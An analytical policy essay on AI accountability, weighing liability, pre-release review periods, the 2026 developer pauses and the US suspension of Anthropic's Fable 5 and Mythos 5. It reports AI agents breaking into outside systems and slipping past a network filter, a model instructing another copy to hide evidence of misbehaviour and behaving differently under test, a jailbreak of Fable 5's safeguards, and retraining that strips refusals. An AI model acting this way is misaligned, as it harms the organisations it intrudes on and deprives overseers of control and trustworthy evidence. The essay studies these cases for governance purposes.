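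Courts have long judged past conduct in this way. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. The court found a breach of the duty of care, even though most tugboats didn't carry one, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost. The ruling could not recover the cargo, but it gave other tugboat owners a reason to buy a radio. The paper argues that voluntary AI safety standards may already have some legal force in the United States for the same reason, since a court could treat them as evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done.

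### When the threat of damages is enough

Liability is the form of late accountability that economists have studied most closely, and its effects are easier to calculate than those of a hearing. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, asks when the state should rely on lawsuits after an accident and when it should regulate safety beforehand. He finds that the answer depends on four conditions:

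- **Knowledge.** If firms understand their risks better than regulators do, liability is preferable, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the firms. AI developers usually know more about their models than any official does, although they may know less than they need to.
- **Ability to pay.** Liability works badly if the harm could exceed what the firm owns, because the firm can ignore the part it would never have to pay.
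- **Chance of a lawsuit.** Liability also works badly if victims are unlikely to sue. They may not know who harmed them, for example, if a criminal used a downloaded copy of a model and left no trace of which one.
- **Administrative costs.** Courts have work to do only when somebody suffers harm, while a regulator has to supervise everyone. This favours liability if accidents are rare. It matters less for frontier AI, because there are few developers to supervise.

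Shavell concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents, but that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct regulation. His earlier paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), explains why using both is often better than using either alone. Regulators get some rules wrong because they lack information, and firms take too little care under liability because they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

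For frontier AI, the first and fourth conditions somewhat support liability, while the second and third count against it. The condition about ability to pay is probably the most important for irreversible decisions, because the worst harms might far exceed what any company could pay.

Suppose a precaution costs $5bn and reduces the chance of a $1,000bn harm from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. It saves society $10bn in expectation, so it is worth buying. But a firm with assets of $100bn can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves the firm only 1 per cent of $100bn, or $1bn. If the firm cares only about money, it will skip the precaution.

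More generally, a firm with assets *A* that faces a possible harm *H* will buy a precaution that costs *c* and reduces the risk by Δ*p* only if

*c* < Δ*p* × (the smaller of *A* and *H*).

Here the firm would buy the precaution only if its assets exceeded $500bn. A lawsuit that victims might lose has the same effect as limited assets. If victims could win only half of all cases, even a firm worth $1,000bn would save $5bn in expected damages by buying the precaution and would have no reason to prefer it.

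Many economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It also means that the threat of liability eventually stops growing with the harm. An essay in Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the death toll might instead be two million.

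### Weil's reply

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks better liability rules could overcome much of this problem. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could pay compensation. He proposes that courts make developers pay for this risk earlier, by awarding punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) when a smaller accident shows that a developer had been taking it. According to a Harvard College (2026) notice for one of his talks, his plan would also make developers strictly liable, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness, and would require developers to buy more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase.

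To add near misses to the example, suppose the same weakness in the firm's safeguards could also cause a $1bn accident, and that the precaution cuts the probability of this accident from 20 to 10 per cent. The catastrophe has a probability of 2 per cent and would leave $900bn of harm unpaid, so the firm can ignore an expected loss of $18bn. To make the firm take this loss into account, a court would have to add $18bn ÷ 0.2 = $90bn in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened. In the table, we assume that insurers can see whether the firm has taken the precaution and set their premiums accordingly.

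| Liability rule | What the firm saves by taking the $5bn precaution | Does it take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | $1.1bn | No |
| Ordinary damages and $300bn of compulsory insurance | $4.1bn | No |
| Ordinary damages and $90bn of punitive damages per near miss | $10.1bn | Yes |
| $300bn of compulsory insurance and $60bn of punitive damages per near miss | $10.1bn | Yes |

With punitive damages, the firm saves as much as society does, even though the catastrophe has not happened. Insurance makes the scheme more practical because it reduces the amount a court has to add. It also gives private insurers a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards. The figures are invented, but the mechanism is sound and is a strong argument against the claim that accountability has to wait for the irreversible harm.

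The scheme depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. If the smaller accident were only as likely as the catastrophe, the punitive award would have to be $900bn, which the firm couldn't pay either. In this example, near misses have to be about nine times as likely as catastrophes for the scheme to work without insurance. Weil acknowledged that liability can deter large incidents only if they are associated with more likely small ones, and that some of the threats people worry about most may not produce such warnings. He was not sure that any politically realistic policy would do much about those threats.

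The scheme also gives developers a reason to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. For $5bn, the firm might install a filter that stops the smaller accidents but does nothing about the larger danger, and under the $90bn rule this would save it about $18bn. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil conceded that firms might eliminate warning shots in this way. He answers that punitive damages should be highest for accidents whose frequency rises and falls with the catastrophic risk. This is the right principle, but a court would have to estimate that relationship without having seen the catastrophe, and much of liability's advantage was that it avoided such forecasts.

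American courts might also refuse to award so much. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of much more than a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is ninety times the compensation. Compulsory insurance also has limits. Kierans and colleagues point out that American law caps the liability of nuclear operators at the insurance available to the industry, which helps accident victims get paid quickly but does not limit the harm.

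Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung support liability but argued that it should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replied that liability deserves the central role because it deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. Weil's argument seems stronger for harms that developers can pay for and that come with many smaller accidents, but Shavell's conditions favour his opponents' view for the largest harms.

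### Harms without a court and officials without damages

The threat of a lawsuit cannot deter a developer from causing a harm that no court could address afterwards. If an AI system caused human extinction, there would be no claimant and no court, and if people permanently lost control of AI systems, courts might survive but have no power over what mattered. Punitive damages for earlier accidents could still have some effect, but only if such accidents happened and courts recognised them as warnings of the larger harm.

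A developer's staff would also die in a human extinction, which gives them a reason for caution even if they never have to answer to anyone. That reason is probably not enough, because people accept small risks to their own lives for large rewards, and staff who did so here would also be accepting the risk for everyone else. They may also believe that a competitor would take the same risk if they did not.

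The calculation changes again if an official makes the decision. Had the AI authority released the model, a court might order the state to pay compensation, but the money would come from taxpayers. The head of the authority would risk a job and a reputation. Those losses are capped, as a firm's are by its assets, so a $1,000bn disaster would be little worse for the head than a $1bn scandal. Weil's plan has no obvious equivalent for officials, because insurance and punitive damages work by changing what the decision-maker expects to pay. A legislature could dismiss officials for near misses, which would at least impose the penalty before a disaster.

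Fear of an inquiry can also make officials too cautious. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as its example, argues that officials under external monitoring may worry excessively about being investigated. An authority's head might refuse a useful model because people notice the harm from a release more readily than the benefits lost by blocking one. If the harm would be irreversible, we might accept some of this excess caution. But the bias depends on what the forum blames people for, and a legislature worried about falling behind another country could push the head towards too little caution.

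### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some of their work in the summer of 2026, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for deployment, and kept its largest planned training run of this type on hold until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

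OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. The Press Trust of India reported that the pause came after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. A few days later, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

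The pauses look most like learning between decisions. Both companies found that their safeguards were worse than they had thought and stopped some work while they improved them. The damage was small enough that they still had many later decisions to improve, which is when answering afterwards works best. But the learning was incomplete, since OpenAI had to stop again within weeks of restarting.

It is less clear that accountability produced the learning. Bovens's definition of accountability requires a forum to answer to, and a company that finds its own mistake and pauses has learned without one. Fear of blame may have contributed. The break-ins had victims who could complain or sue, and both companies chose to tell the public what they were doing. But a company worried only about the danger might have done the same. Records of what executives said before each pause would help separate the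 motives, as would a similar incident that no outsider had learned about.

The pauses also delayed the companies by weeks, and a firm willing to accept a short delay may not be willing to give up a valuable release permanently. We are also much more likely to hear about it when a company stops, possibly from fear of blame, than when that fear is too weak to stop it.

The shelved release is better evidence for checks made in advance than for accountability afterwards. OpenAI tested the model while it still had sole control of it, found a problem, and changed its plans before the public could use the model. Expected accountability may still have been part of the reason, since a company that fears lawsuits and hearings has more reason to run such tests and act on the results. But without the tests, the company might not have known there was anything to fear. OpenAI was also judging its own model,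 so if it had decided to release the model despite the results, outsiders might have been able to do no more than warn that it would be blamed later.

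## The case against holding decisions back for review

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra by choice. A compulsory wait would let outsiders examine a model before release even if its developer wanted to go ahead. Many people object to this, and some opposed even a voluntary version. In May 2026, President Trump was about to sign an executive order inviting developers to give American security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he postponed it while executives were on their way to the ceremony. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had lobbied against the order, as had Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop such models. Trump signed an order in June that cut the period to 30 days, according to *Trump Signs Previously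 Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the advisory firm BGR.

### Delay and lost leads

Trump said the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way. Sacks, in Kahn's account, believes regulation would delay the benefits of AI and could make the country lose a race with China that might be existential. Delayed benefits and a lost race are different losses, and each needs its own reply.

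Delaying a model's benefits can do serious harm. If a model could help prevent 1,000 deaths a year, holding it back for 30 days could mean about 80 more deaths. Delay can also make people less secure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that Anthropic's Mythos model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. Attackers could exploit these vulnerabilities, but the software's maintainers could also repair them, and they cannot start until they have the model or its findings.

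One reply is that a wait before public release doesn't have to keep a model from everyone. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public but gave it to selected companies that maintain important software. But officials can block this kind of limited access too. Kahn cites press reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access, and under the June order the 30-day period comes before even trusted partners receive a model. An exception for defenders would make a wait less harmful.

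Another reply is that some delay is worth accepting. In the earlier worked example, a review that caught half the dangerous models was worthwhile even if the delay lost about a quarter of a safe model's benefit, provided nobody could undo any of the harm.

The risk of losing a lead is a harder objection to answer. If a careful developer waits and a careless one does not, the careless one may get ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. If the first developer of a very powerful system gained an advantage that nobody could overcome, the decision to wait would itself be irreversible.

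However, this is mainly an argument against waiting alone. A compulsory wait also binds a developer's domestic competitors, which removes part of what makes voluntary pauses difficult, but it doesn't bind foreign developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that stops on training and release should take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed up, just as a treaty may bind nobody until enough countries ratify it. This would protect laboratories from having to stop alone, but not from competition with a rival that refuses to sign.

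The argument also does not apply well to open-weight release. A developer that publishes its weights gives them to its rivals too, including the careless ones. If the aim is to preserve a technical lead, waiting to publish probably helps.

### How much a month matters

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, using a stricter version of the measure, put the doubling time at about four months in May. If these trends continue, models would improve as follows during a wait:

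| Length of wait | Growth if task length doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 8% | 12% |
| 30 days | 19% | 26% |
| 90 days | 67% | 102% |

The difference between the May draft and the June order was therefore considerable. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that level, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued. A broader index from the research institute Epoch AI shows less dramatic growth. In September, Epoch put it at about 14 points a year, or little more than one point in 30 days. GPT-6 Astra, which came out 13 months after GPT-5, scored 17 points higher.

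These figures measure how far the frontier moves during a wait, not how much ground the developer loses. If a developer can keep working on its next model while reviewers examine the last one, a 30-day wait makes every release a month late, but the delays do not add up. A wait before training or internal use could set the developer back much more, because developers use each model to help build the next. Suppose a generation takes four months and a review adds a month that the developer cannot use for anything else. In 20 months, the developer would complete four generations and an unregulated rival five, and the gap would keep growing. The rivalry objection is therefore stronger against these earlier waits than against a wait before release.

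Thirty days is also longer than several recent outside evaluations listed in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. In the summer of 2025, METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before release and spent three weeks evaluating it. That November, it spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In April 2026, SecureBio, which studies biological risks, spent eight days on GPT-5.5. These examples suggest that a 30-day wait could be long enough for the kind of evaluation some developers already allow, if the evaluators receive access on the first day. Three examples with different tests are not enough to establish that evaluations are getting shorter.

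This doesn't mean 30 days is enough. METR noted in its report on another model that the work had taken "only three weeks", and evaluators may have to stop for a release date before they run out of questions. To find out how much time checking needs, somebody has to measure it separately from the time the developer allows.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long they take to build a model and how long it takes to check it. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to establish what the system can now do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained. Under their proposal, the developer may not set a deadline for the team and must announce in advance what has to be finished before the developer's next major step.

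Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that neither the two times nor their ratio measures safety, and they see no reason in principle why checking should take less time than training. A widening gap is only a sign that the backlog they call review debt may be growing. Developers could also manipulate the numbers, for example by starting the first clock late or defining the review narrowly, so the paper proposes that an independent supervisor keep both clocks and the underlying logs. A developer could start publishing its own figures before such a supervisor existed, but outsiders would have less reason to believe them.

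### What reviewers cannot know yet

Delaying a decision for review helps only if reviewers can discover the potential harms in that time. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but cannot foresee its harmful effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Someone reviewing the first cars could easily have restricted them but would probably not have predicted smog.

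AI review faces Collingridge's dilemma because many uses of a general-purpose model appear only after release. A model's dangerous properties may also be hard to find. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that these properties are likely to arise during training, when it is hardest to establish what a model can and will do. A reviewer at that stage might block a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

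The dilemma is not a reason to wait for the evidence, though, if the decision is irreversible. Collingridge was mostly concerned with technologies that become costly to change. If a developer publishes dangerous weights, better knowledge may arrive when no change is possible. He recommended preferring decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply if they prove wrong. For AI, this is another reason to hold a hosted trial before publishing the weights. It also means that reviewers can be useful without predicting everything, by asking whether the developer could still withdraw the model if something unexpected happened.

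More worryingly, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) observed that the model reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment. OpenAI had also reported incidents from internal use, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. According to METR, the usual pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

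This is good evidence that brief external tests can give false reassurance. It is weaker evidence against review in general, since METR learned of the incidents because OpenAI monitored the model's internal use and shared what it found. A reviewer with access to such monitoring could examine months of ordinary work instead of a few weeks of tests, but greater access would also expose more of the developer's secrets.

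### Secrets and attacks

A developer that has to announce a powerful model before release tells more people that there is something worth stealing. If it also has to hand over technical details, spies and criminals have another place to look for them. The text of a law can also reveal sensitive information. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a law that singles out especially dangerous algorithmic secrets for regulation, and point out that describing those secrets precisely enough to regulate them might help foreign adversaries.

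Giving reviewers access to a model carries real risk, but how much depends on what they receive. Evaluators can run many tests through the developer's own servers without holding a copy of the weights. The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), subjects government access to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These safeguards can fail, but developers already accept similar risks when they share unreleased models with business partners.

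Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the supervisor keep the evidence while the public learns that a decision was made, who made it and whether anyone challenged it. Officials could classify a record's contents but never its existence. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that even this limited disclosure may reveal a weakness or help outsiders identify whom to pressure.

A government can protect a model's secrets without keeping the whole review procedure secret. Publishing the deadline for a review, the official who decides and the way to appeal would reveal nothing about how any model works. Withholding some test questions is easier to justify, since a developer could train its model to pass them. In October 2026 the American government had still not published the framework that the June order called for. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders did not know which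 models it covered or who had access to it. Stan (2026) objects in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had seen the rules in advance, while most open-source developers had not. If so, the secrecy gave the largest developers an advantage over the rivals who most needed to know the rules.

### A power to stop can be abused

Sacks reportedly told Trump that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing regime in practice and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. Three months later, in August, the left-leaning Center for American Progress agreed with the first point. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the president had taken control of the release of frontier models without explicit authority from Congress.

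The June order ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". The Center thinks OpenAI complied partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. Axios reported on 8 July, twelve days after the limited launch, that the administration had approved a broad launch.

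A twelve-day delay is short, and the Center mainly objects to who could impose it and on what grounds. In its hypothetical examples of abuse, a president could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats, block one company's model while approving one from a competitor he had invested in, or secretly demand changes to a model's answers about politics. The Center does not claim that any of this has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

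The Center is a frequent critic of Trump, but the libertarian Cato Institute has similar worries. Its *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that the executive can punish an AI company without following a specific statute or publishing its reasons, and that officials could use this power against models they consider "too woke" or biased. Agreement between such different organisations suggests that the worry is not just a product of dislike for one president.

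The Center and Anthropic propose different remedies. The Center wants Congress to create a clear process for frontier models, which might let the president temporarily restrict one. Any restriction, under any law, would require public disclosure and let the developer challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would leave suspensions to a federal judge, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

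These safeguards rely heavily on accountability after the fact, which often works better for a decision to block a model than for a decision to release one. If a court finds after a month that officials had no good reason to block a model, the developer can still release it, but no ruling can recall published weights. Blocking a model can sometimes do permanent harm too. A court could not rerun an election that one party fought with better AI, and a small developer might go bankrupt while it waited for judgment. These risks are a good reason to require quick rulings and to make restrictions expire unless officials renew them.

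The Cato Institute prefers to avoid government licensing and, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, praises an arrangement in which companies set up internal controls, choose their own outside auditors and have a board committee read the results. This would give officials fewer chances to interfere, and a court could later use the audits to distinguish recklessness from bad luck. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor may influence what the auditor finds. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts before both firms collapsed. The researchers would instead pay reviewers from a common fund and give them the power to stop specified actions.

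Even a well-funded independent reviewer might be too reluctant to use its power to hold decisions back. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and raised concerns for years, but it never used its strongest measure before the bank collapsed in 2023. A reviewer can therefore fail by giving in to the industry as well as by bullying it. Requiring the reviewer to publish its reasons helps prevent both failures, provided it must also explain decisions not to act.

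### Reviewing models or supervising developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that rules for particular models often regulate the wrong thing. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, which performed better when it used more computing power after training, while answering a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

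A law could refer to dangerous abilities directly, but developers would then have a reason not to look for them. A law for "new" models would also have to define what counts as new, which is hard because developers constantly modify, combine and retrain existing models. Some risks do not come from a single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from thieves, run hundreds of small models together, or use a model internally alongside other systems that make it more dangerous.

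They propose regulating the companies at the frontier, for instance those that spend more than $1bn a year on AI research and development. A company might have to report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any of its systems, including those it uses only internally. They compare this with banking, where a firm's conduct can make a safe product risky overnight. Medicines are different, because a drug's maker can usually do little to make it more dangerous once it has left the factory.

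One objection is that companies could divide their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to look through such arrangements and that few companies could plausibly be at the frontier. They admit that they have no very good solution to another objection, that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller developers.

Their argument counts against a review that depends on a fixed definition of a dangerous model, but not against advance review in general. They mention that a company might have to disclose a major decision that could greatly increase capability or create a substantial risk, even if it didn't involve a new model. A legislature could add a waiting period to that duty. The rules would apply to companies based on their spending, and a company would have to give notice when it planned such a decision. Some check of this kind still seems necessary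 before a company publishes weights, because supervising the company afterwards does nothing about the copies other people already have.

### When the remedies conflict

A legislature could answer many of these objections by setting a short deadline for reviews, publishing the rules and limiting the reviewer's power. But others apply to any advance review. Useful models would still arrive later, foreign rivals might not wait, and reviewers would miss dangers that appear only in use. People might also trust a model too much because it had passed. These problems are easiest to accept when a decision could cause large and permanent harm.

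The improvements also interfere with each other. A shorter deadline leaves less time for the deep access that METR thinks necessary. Clearer rules make arbitrary decisions harder but make it easier for a developer to prepare only for the tests. A right of appeal protects developers from abuse, but it may extend the wait for a model that turns out to be safe.

It is particularly difficult to decide what should happen if the deadline arrives before the review is finished. Letting the developer go ahead prevents officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but the developer can then gain by withholding information until time runs out. If the developer must keep waiting, officials can delay the model indefinitely without giving a reason. A reasonable compromise would let the developer go ahead by default after the deadline, but count the review period only from when the reviewers have the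 access they need. If the two sides disagree about when that was, a court could decide quickly.

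## Which AI decisions can be undone

Letting a developer go ahead when a reviewer runs out of time is a large concession, rather than a small one, if nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. The earlier worked example expressed this as *r*, the share of harm that people could undo later. To estimate *r* for a real decision, we need to ask what people could undo, who could do it, how fast, and what would remain. The answers change over time. A model that is easy to withdraw in its first week may be much harder to withdraw once hospitals rely on it.

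### Training, internal use and network access

A developer can stop a training run at any point and delete the weights. This undoes most of the decision to train the model, but only if the developer's security was good throughout, because a thief who has copied the weights still has them, and the developer may not know about the theft. Even if no copies remain, the staff remember which data and methods worked, so they could train a similar model with less effort, and they take that knowledge with them if they change jobs.

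A developer can also stop using a model internally within hours, but the model's work is harder to remove. By then, the model may have written software that the company runs, produced training data for the next model, or graded the next model's answers during training. To undo these effects, the developer would have to identify and replace the files and data that came from the old model.

Reading the training data for signs of trouble may not be enough. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and used them to train another copy of the original model. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent, although its new training data contained only numbers. They found a similar effect with a model they had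 trained to behave badly. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models, so it matters most to a developer that builds successive models from the same one.

A fondness for owls is very different from a dangerous flaw, and it is unclear how much passes between models in ordinary development. But a developer that discovered a serious problem in an internal model might have to retrain its successors from an earlier starting point, which would probably become more expensive with each generation.

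A developer can quickly withdraw a model's network access but usually cannot undo what the model has already done on other people's computers. The owners of those computers have to repair them, and can start only when somebody tells them. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. As Rosenbacke and colleagues report, it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and entered the live systems of real organisations. Without the transcripts, Anthropic might never have known about these incidents.

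### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best evidence about hosted models comes from June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models three days after releasing them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June, share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems.

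Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic and the government disagree about what happened after the government learned of the researchers' report. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) describes both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to David Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic maintained that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

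At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The company now needed a licence to export either model or to let any foreign national, including its own employees, use them. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Both models were offline by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order.

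Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company without first consulting the public. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also allow the department to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Lutnick's letter named China and Russia, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

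Both grounds were open to challenge. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, had acknowledged to a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said that none was necessary.

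The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, but he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of American organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

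In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. By the company's account, the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more programming requests that were harmless. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that the company had also agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity.

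It is hard to tell whether the new classifier or the promises mattered more. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code as Fable 5. If so, the technique had added little danger for the fix to remove. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but it also reported that testers at the Commerce Department's AI centre had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

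### What the suspension tested

The episode is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly. The shutdown came less than seven hours after the letter and also covered other companies' platforms, such as Amazon's. Customers had no copies of the weights to give up. The withdrawal was just as reversible, and Anthropic has since released newer versions, including *Claude Fable 5.2*.

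We learn much less from the episode about whether anyone can undo harm that a hosted model has caused. Nobody has shown that Fable 5 caused serious harm in its three days, so there was little to repair. If a user had discovered a vulnerability with its help, that user would still have known about it on 13 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the company kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. These records might help the company find such cases and identify an attacker or warn the victim.

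Users may also keep part of the model's ability through distillation, which means sending a model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has often warned of foreign laboratories doing this to its models. Three days may be too short to collect enough answers, but a competitor could collect a great many in a year. The model trained on those answers would remain in use even if the original were withdrawn.

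Withdrawing a model also removes only the abilities that people cannot find elsewhere. One of the models that reproduced the demonstration in Anthropic's tests was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Switching off Fable 5 could not stop people from using Kimi K2.7. A recall therefore becomes less useful as rival models catch up.

Finally, someone had to notice the problem. Anthropic, the American and British governments and several outside groups had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, but the government acted on a report from Amazon, a company with the skill to find the technique and the standing to make officials listen. A recall power would not have helped if only criminals had found the technique.

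### Published weights

If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, Lutnick's letter three days later would have achieved very little. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The order had such an immediate effect because a hosted model depends on servers, which are a chokepoint. Published weights have no such chokepoint, and they may also be exempt from American export regulations, which make an exception for widely disseminated software.

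Developers start copying a model almost as soon as its weights are published. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025. About a week later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, reported that developers on its platform had already made more than 500 modified versions, which had been downloaded 2.5 million times in total. Hugging Face could delete all of these from its site, and cloud companies could refuse to run the model. This would help somewhat, by making the model less convenient for casual users to obtain. But the people who most want a dangerous model are the least likely to delete their copies when asked.

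Published models also lose their safeguards more easily. A developer that hosts a model can screen every request with a classifier like Anthropic's, but somebody running their own copy can leave the classifier out or retrain the model to stop refusing. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Perplexity used about 40,000 example prompts and reported that the model reasoned as well as before. Many people would welcome this change, but it took an outside company less than a month to remove something the original developer had trained the model to do, and other people could remove refusals that exist for better reasons.

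A developer can make this harder by acting earlier. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dangerous biology from the training data of fairly small models. These models withstood much more retraining on the subject than models with conventional safeguards, with no noticeable loss of other abilities. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The method works best when developers can separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge, so it may be less suitable for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

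For an open-weight model, some of the most useful checks may therefore come before training, when the developer can still choose the data. A check just before publication matters too, but it should test what the model could do after outsiders alter it. OpenAI tried this in August 2025, before publishing its gpt-oss models. It retrained one of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that the retrained model stayed below its threshold for high risk.

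Such a test cannot cover everything people may do later. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, especially because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. If someone connects a new tool and discovers a new danger, a developer that hosts its model can respond, while one that has published the weights can only warn people.

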